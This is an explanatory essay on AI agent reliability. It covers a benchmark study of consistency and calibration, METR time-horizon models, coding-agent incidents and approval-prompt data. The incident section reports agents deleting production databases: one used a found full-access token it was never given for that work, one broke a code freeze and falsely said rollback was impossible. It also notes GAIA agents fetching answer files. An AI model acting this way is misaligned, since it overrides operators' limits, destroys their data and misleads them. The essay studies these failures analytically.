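Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of these correctly. The other was 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

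The researchers planned five runs of every task. Where possible, they set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and server load. They then changed the conditions in three ways. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The test software made each call to an outside tool fail with a probability of 0.2, for example by timing out. It also changed the names of data fields and the format of dates.

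After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the records of each run and looked for broken rules. The study turns all this into twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
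- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- Safety is 1 minus the share of runs that break a rule multiplied by the average severity of those violations.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

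Outcome consistency, the most important of the consistency measures, depends only on whether the agent passes or fails. If p is the share of runs in which an agent passes a given task, its score on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

Two hypothetical agents each have 90% accuracy. The steady agent always passes the same nine of every ten tasks and always fails the other one. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of passing any task, so it scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on each.

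| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks passed in at least one of five runs | 90% | 99.999% |

A customer who asks once has the same chance of success with either agent, but the difference matters more to the operator. If the steady agent passes a task in testing, it will pass that task in use, while one pass by the erratic agent is much weaker evidence that it will pass again. The erratic agent will also treat identical customers differently. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that, given the same request and policy each time, approves a refund in three runs and refuses it in two.

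When an agent consistently fails on the same kinds of request, its failures always affect the same people. If it mishandles every request from customers with two surnames, trying again won't help them. If its failures instead varied from one attempt to the next, a second attempt would usually work.

Outcome consistency scores are slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent whose every result was a coin toss would score about 0.2 on average over five runs, because some tasks would come out the same way four or five times by luck. Princeton's published τ-bench scores seem to come from even fewer runs than the paper describes. Its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives the OpenAI model an accuracy of 79.5%. That matches 62 passes in 78 attempts, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no number of passes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The model's outcome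 consistency of 0.829 is also exactly what three runs would produce if the results varied on five of the 26 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19 tasks every time, which is about 70% of them.

Older figures from the study understate consistency. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the first version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that passed four runs out of five scored no better than one that passed three. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it for the final paper.

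### Failures that repeat but that nobody can foresee

Measuring outcome consistency requires known correct answers, which an operator doesn't have for future requests. Even if an agent consistently succeeds on nine tasks in ten and fails on the other, its failures may share no feature that anyone can recognise in advance. To let it act alone on the tasks it can do, the operator needs some sign of which ones it will fail.

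The agent's confidence could be that sign if it is higher on tasks the agent gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this as discrimination. They pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual success rate, without discriminating between the tasks the agent gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and reports 90% confidence on all of them. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for choosing which tasks to check. Another agent with the same accuracy reports 95% on each task it gets right and 30% on each task it gets wrong. This agent is less well calibrated, since it is always right when it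 reports 95% and always wrong when it reports 30%, but it is much more useful because the operator can send the ten doubtful tasks to a person.

The study's predictability score combines the two qualities, and it can be high even when an agent has no discrimination. The agent that always reports 90% scores 0.91. An agent with accuracy a that always reports its own average scores 1 − a(1 − a), which rises as accuracy climbs above 50%. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, this formula gives 0.837, and the actual score was 0.844. Most of its predictability score therefore reflects its accuracy, so an operator who wants to know when to step in should look at discrimination separately.

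The study asks agents for their confidence after they have finished a task, because users of commercial models can easily do the same. But by then an airline agent has already paid the refund or cancelled the booking. A low score can prompt someone to review the action and perhaps reverse it, but if the action is irreversible, the warning has to come before the agent acts.

τ-bench also gives agents little credit for asking for help. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person, this should count as reliable behaviour. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so on a task that calls for a change, an agent that hands over the case fails just like an agent that cancels the wrong flight. An operator deciding whether to let an agent act alone would want to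 count these separately.

### What improved and what did not

On Princeton's tracker, models' average accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

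The size of the gap depends partly on the scale. A model that usually fails can still earn a high reliability score, because it fails consistently and a change in conditions can hardly make it worse. Princeton's page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists this small Anthropic model from 2024 with an accuracy of 20.5% but a robustness of 0.98, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. Scores that start high also have little room to rise. Going from 0.69 to 0.87 cuts the distance from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that progress in reliability can be slower than progress in accuracy without being slow.

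The separate measures are more informative than the overall score. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page let readers compare older and newer models from the same companies. In the table, "rephrasing" is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when the instructions are reworded.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Rephrasing | Calibration | Discrimination |
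|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
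| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Outcome consistency rose in all three comparisons but remains low for systems meant to act alone. Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of work. GPT-5.5's overall consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, while the open web used in GAIA gives them many more ways to go wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to reach an answer.

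Agents repeating a task tend to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. On GAIA, the cost of the same task also varied widely between runs, and Gemini models and many Claude models took far more steps on hard questions. An operator might accept this in an assistant, but it makes the bill and the waiting time hard to plan for when an agent runs unattended.

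Most models handled tool failures well, but the test was fairly easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would have failed permanently. Rephrasing the questions hurt performance more. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88% of its accuracy on GAIA, falling from 79% to about 70%, when the questions were reworded in casual language. Some of that loss may be due to how GPT-4o reworded them. An automatic filter removed only formatting debris and very short texts, so it would not have caught changes in meaning.

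Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved as much. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was much better than its predecessor at estimating its overall success rate, but much worse at telling its successes from its failures. It fails about one question in five, and its confidence gives little indication of which ones. Discrimination may have worsened because the older model failed many questions that were obviously too hard for it. The newer model can answer most of those, and its remaining failures may be harder to predict.

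GPT-5.5 had a discrimination of 0.72 on τ-bench, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. Its confidence still didn't reliably separate successes from failures, because in more than a quarter of pairs of one success and one failure, it was not more confident about the success. Rabanser and colleagues found that for most of the models, letting an agent act only on the τ-bench tasks it was most confident about worked no better than choosing tasks at random.

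### Broken rules

On τ-bench, the study checks whether agents follow four kinds of rule. An agent must not change bookings without permission, must charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and not let customers talk it out of company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

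GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of its 78 runs (6.4%). The study rates the severity of each violating run as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on the worst violation in that run. GPT-5.5's five violating runs averaged 0.6, so at least one was rated 1. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

GPT-5.5 is an example of why the researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score. Its safety score was 0.96, even though at least one of its runs included a violation of the worst kind. Averaging safety in as a fourth part would have raised its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers treat any decline in the separate safety score as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for it.

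This works only if people read both scores. Claude 3 Haiku's overall reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench sounds mediocre rather than alarming, yet the model broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs. The study also gives no limit for how many violations, or how severe, should rule out autonomous use, so an operator would have to set one for each kind of harm.

The safety figures are also the least certain in the study, because a language model, GPT-4o, judged the runs. One misjudged run would change GPT-5.5's count of five violating runs by a fifth. GPT-5.2 had four, and the difference is too small to show which model is safer.

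### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues agree with critics that consistency is not always desirable, and suggest that users leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose. A writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, and an agent that can try a different route may recover from a problem that would stop a more rigid one. Leaving out measures is reasonable when they describe how an agent works, such as the order of its steps. Varying outcomes are much harder to defend when decisions take effect without review. A bank may not care in what order an agent reads the documents in a loan application, but it should care if the agent approves the application on Monday and refuses the same one on Tuesday.

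A more serious objection is that the study uses only two benchmarks and one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A different scaffold could change the results. The researchers also found that agents taking the GAIA benchmark could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites that host them. An agent that looks up the answer will seem both accurate and consistent. Princeton has since closed these routes and retested the agents.

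Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, describes the operating conditions, and gives evidence for the exact system in use. Rabanser and colleagues accept the usual definition but think nobody can apply it to general agents yet, because the range of tasks is open-ended and people disagree about what counts as a failure. They offer their measures as a starting point. GPT-5.5's overall reliability score of 0.89 can help someone compare it with another model on τ-bench, but the score isn't a probability, so an airline can't use it to predict how many bookings will go wrong.

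The study is also far too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of not appearing in any of them. Even if no run caused harm, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of three. Running the same 26 tasks more often would help only with harms that occur at random. Harms that depend on the kind of request can be found only by testing more tasks. Even if none of the 26 tasks triggered such a harm, up to about 11% of requests still could. The study remains useful for comparing models, but an operator could not use it as evidence that the tail of the distribution is safe.

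### Models released since June 2026

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, and the researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The results therefore cover only models at least half a year old, and later ones may do better on any of these measures.

Some evidence suggests that a newer model can also be worse. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks under matched settings, including when it had to succeed repeatedly. Toloka sells AI evaluations and training data, so it has an interest in showing that such tests are necessary. It also tested the two models at different times and could not rule out hidden changes on OpenAI's side. It concludes only that the models' ranking depends on how the evaluation is set up. Still, the result is one more reason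 for an operator to rerun its own tests before switching models.

### Three to five nines

Consistency may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, well before an agent is perfect. An agent with accuracy a cannot have a long-run outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy this minimum is only 0.36, so equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency. At 99% it is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Both points are reasonable, but if an agent handles nearly all of an operator's own tasks correctly, its inconsistency on harder ones doesn't matter to that operator.

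Rabanser and colleagues want three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes autonomous work. They consider 99% too low when the remaining failures are unpredictable. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach three nines, though they leave the question open.

This threshold is a judgement that isn't based on the consequences of any particular failure. It also covers a wide range. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day with three nines and once every ten days with five. Ten wrong seat assignments a day would be a nuisance for an airline, but one wrong drug dose every ten days could be intolerable for a hospital. Aviation avoids this problem by setting targets according to severity. Its target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, and it allows lesser faults more often.

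The best of the 15 models had an average accuracy of 80.0%, far below even the lower end of the range. Benchmarks of this kind could not confirm 99.9% reliability even if a model had reached it. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%. The answer keys would also have to be at least as accurate as the agent. If one key in a hundred is wrong, an agent that does everything correctly will score 99%. Nearly half of the original τ-bench airline tasks had errors.

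## Reliability on longer tasks

Changing an airline booking takes an agent only a few steps. Companies also want agents to do work that would take a skilled person days, and every extra step is another chance for a mistake that ruins the whole job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes widely used measurements of how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### Measuring a time horizon

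A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. The horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many agents could split them. The parts of a long task depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem.

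For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) rearranges this to give the horizon for any success rate p:

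T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR uses 50% for its main figure because that is the easiest point on the curve to estimate well. Few operators would let an agent act alone on work it fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result, as wrong answer keys did on τ-bench.

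The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. For the two older models, the 80% horizon was 18% to 25% of the 50% horizon. At the same ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five to seven hours.

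Estimates of long horizons are very uncertain. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few. In May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

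The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in them could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. METR therefore has better evidence for how fast horizons are growing than for how long they are.

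### How errors compound

If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the job is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 10-step job about 90% of the time, a 69-step job half the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. To complete 100-step jobs 99% of the time, it would have to fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

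Agents can notice and repair their mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and try again. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors, its rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, and its success rate on 100-step jobs rises from 37% to 90%. However, an agent can repair only the errors that it can detect and undo. If it misreads an instruction, the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

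### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. If T₅₀ is the half-life, then

P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

In the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured figure was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data, and 18% for GPT-5, which is a poorer match.

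The table applies the half-life model to a 27-hour horizon. It also shows what METR's curve would give if β were about 0.81, the value that GPT-5's two horizons imply. Both columns are illustrations, because nobody has measured these agents at 99% or 99.9% reliability.

| Success rate required | Longest task: half-life model | Longest task: METR's curve, β = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
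| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 20 seconds |

In the half-life model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human more than three days is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a human less time than a lunch break. METR's curve gives an even shorter limit, and at 99.9% reliability its limit is one-seventh of the half-life model's.

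All four rows of the half-life column describe the same failure rate, about one failure per 39 hours of human working time. Cutting a long job into 23-minute tasks would therefore not reduce the number of failures, but it would limit how much work each failure spoils and let a reviewer step in between tasks. Suppose a reviewer checks a 27-hour job after every hour's worth of work, catches every error, and has the agent redo a failed piece once. If the second attempts fail independently of the first, the chance of completing the job rises from 50% to 98%.

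### How long each nine would take

The same model gives a much more encouraging forecast. The horizon at 99% reliability is 69 times shorter than at 50%, so closing that gap takes log₂(69), or about 6.1, doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a 27-hour horizon at 99% about 22 months after they reached it at 50%. They would reach it at 99.9% after about 34 months, and each additional nine of reliability would take another year.

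Counting from November 2026, that means 99% reliability in September 2028, 99.9% in September 2029 and 99.999% in September 2031. Rabanser and colleagues want three to five nines, or 99.9% to 99.999%, for high-stakes autonomous work. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord expected each further nine to take about two years.

These dates are also illustrations, since they assume that the doubling continues for years and that the curve keeps its shape. If METR's curve with GPT-5's β is the better guide, the wait becomes about 29 months for 99% and 44 months for 99.9%. METR's 2025 data gave doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, which is some evidence that horizons at different success rates grow together. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. But the last few failures may have different causes from the rest, such as an ambiguous instruction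 or a faulty tool, and a more capable model won't necessarily eliminate those failures.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord noted from the start that the people METR tested did not fit the half-life model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them about a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes. Or each person may have a constant failure rate that depends on their skill, in which case the group average would not follow the model.

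Later analyses found a similar pattern in AI agents. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes work by Hamilton that fits the curve exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as a task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant rate and now thinks agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

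If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with a declining failure rate does better on tasks longer than that horizon but worse on shorter ones. A declining rate is therefore worse for an operator who needs high reliability. With a κ of 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 1.4 minutes, compared with 23 minutes in the half-life model.

It may still be wrong to conclude that an agent becomes safer as it works. Some tasks may be harder than others throughout, and the hard ones tend to fail early, so the average failure rate seems to fall as the easier ones remain. Zhao simulated agents whose failure rate was constant within each task but differed between tasks, and fitting the usual curve gave a κ of 0.53. Zhao also proved that a constant, falling or rising failure rate within each task can produce exactly the same curve, so a better fit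 would not show which of the three is correct.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on each task, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for only about one task in 64. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each task.

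Repeated attempts also provide some evidence about how the failure rate changes during a task. If every task of a given length had the same constant failure rate, requiring four successes in four attempts would cut the 50% horizon to a quarter of its length. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that the horizon shrinks by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this result implies that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But that conclusion depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own.

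Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96 than when it stopped there. The largest cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. Both are small open models, and arithmetic is very different from software engineering, but the results are evidence against treating a long task as a series of short ones. If larger agents behave in the same way, splitting up a job could reduce errors even if nobody checks the parts.

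*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. The half-life model puts the 99% and 99.9% horizons at 23 and 2.3 minutes, both within that range. It predicts that AI will fail about a tenth as often on tasks a tenth as long, but if the shorter tasks are nearly as difficult, an operator would gain little by switching to them. The model is a reasonable rule of thumb for success rates between about 50% and 80%, but a poor guide to how much shorter a task must be to raise the success rate from 99% to 99.9%.

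### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when scoring included the overall quality of the work instead of only an automatic check. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task may take an experienced employee much less time. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks.

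The November update included some tasks that are harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would do at work like this.

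The gap appears to be large inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on real work at OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam's comparison exaggerates the gap between OpenAI's figure and METR's, because METR's 27 hours is the horizon at 50% success, not 80%. If the 80% horizon is between five and nine hours, it is still roughly 25 to 45 times OpenAI's figure. Critics have also objected that some requests may be impossible, and if nobody could have done one in five of them, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Even so, an operator would be unwise to assume that an agent's horizon on the operator's own work is anywhere near the benchmark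 figure.

### How bad the failures are

A time horizon, like any success rate, doesn't measure how severe failures are. Two models with 27-hour horizons could have very different tails, and a longer horizon doesn't show that a model's failures have become less severe.

The same mistake can also do more damage in a longer task. In the half-life model, when an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails a 27-hour task, the fatal error comes on average about 12 hours in, measured in human working time. If nobody notices, the agent may build another 15 hours' worth of work on top of it. The operator may lose only a draft, but if the agent has been changing live records or sending payments, someone has to find everything it did after the error and try to reverse it, and some of it may be irreversible.

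## Coding agents with and without human approval

A coding agent can propose a command and wait for a developer to approve it, or run the command itself on a live system. The same model can do both, so coding agents are a good test of whether human approval changes the outcome. Programmers call the system that customers use "production" and keep separate copies for development and testing. In several well-known failures of 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted the production system while working on another task.

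### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software industry forum SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent was not supposed to change any code without his permission, but it deleted the database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025).

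The freeze was an instruction that the software did not enforce. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said should "never be possible".

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

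### PocketOS, April 2026

Both sides have described the best-documented case of 2026 in detail. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the account of PocketOS, the small company Crane founded, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the view of Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

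PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. To get access, it searched for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a command to delete a volume that held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

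Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists three narrower options, but concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a command sent directly by software took effect immediately.

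PocketOS's backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered all the data from its off-site disaster backups and extended the 48-hour undo to commands sent by software.

Crane could not have counted on that recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion 11 days earlier, a Railway employee told another customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

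Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that it would affect only the test environment. Such explanations are weak evidence, because the model composes them afterwards. But the rules did exist, and they prohibited destructive commands unless the user had asked for them.

### A clean-up in February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was watching when an agent deleted his production system. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he explains that he was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure using a file that records what already exists.

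Grigorev had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again. He noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. He then gave it an archive from the old laptop. The agent loaded the old file, which described his whole course platform, and said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this was cleaner than deleting items separately. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

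The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with the automatic backups. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands and for having too few protections against deletion. He had also put the new site in the same Terraform set-up as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

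Both agents caused the damage while trying to fix a smaller problem. Repairs raise an agent's success rate on long tasks, but they can also turn a minor fault into a severe one. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents responding to outages will sometimes make them worse, and that people will step in only after several failed repairs have made the original problem harder to understand.

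### The error and the missing barrier

| | Replit | PocketOS | Grigorev's course platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's error | Deleted data during a freeze | Deleted a volume to fix a login problem | Ran "destroy" with the wrong file loaded |
| The missing barrier | Development work could reach production data | Token with full access, no undo, backups on the same volume | No protection against deletion, backups deleted with the database |
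| Lost at first | Records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | Three months of bookings | Two and a half years of course records |
| Recovered | The data | All data, after more than 30 hours | All data, after 24 hours |

In each case, either a better decision by the agent or a better barrier would have prevented the loss. An operator can't do much about the model's judgement, but can decide what the agent can access and where the backups are kept.

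These recoveries don't show that deleted data can usually be restored. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and deleted it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of months of work. We can't use these stories to estimate how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many similar jobs went well.

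### How much an approval prompt catches

Grigorev saw what the agent was about to do and let it go ahead. This seems to be common, based on Anthropic's data. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Agents are also working longer between stops. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that the longest stretches had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

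A 97% approval rate could come from careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may read a plan more carefully than a single command, or plans may just need changing more often.

Planting errors is a better way to find out how much reviewers catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

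Anthropic tried the same commands on its "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each risky action before it runs. This check blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

In the earlier calculation, the 90% agent was profitable only with a reviewer who caught more than 86% of its errors. If the person who must approve every action catches only 13.6% of the errors, the agent loses about 3.6 per task, close to the 4.1 it loses when it acts alone.

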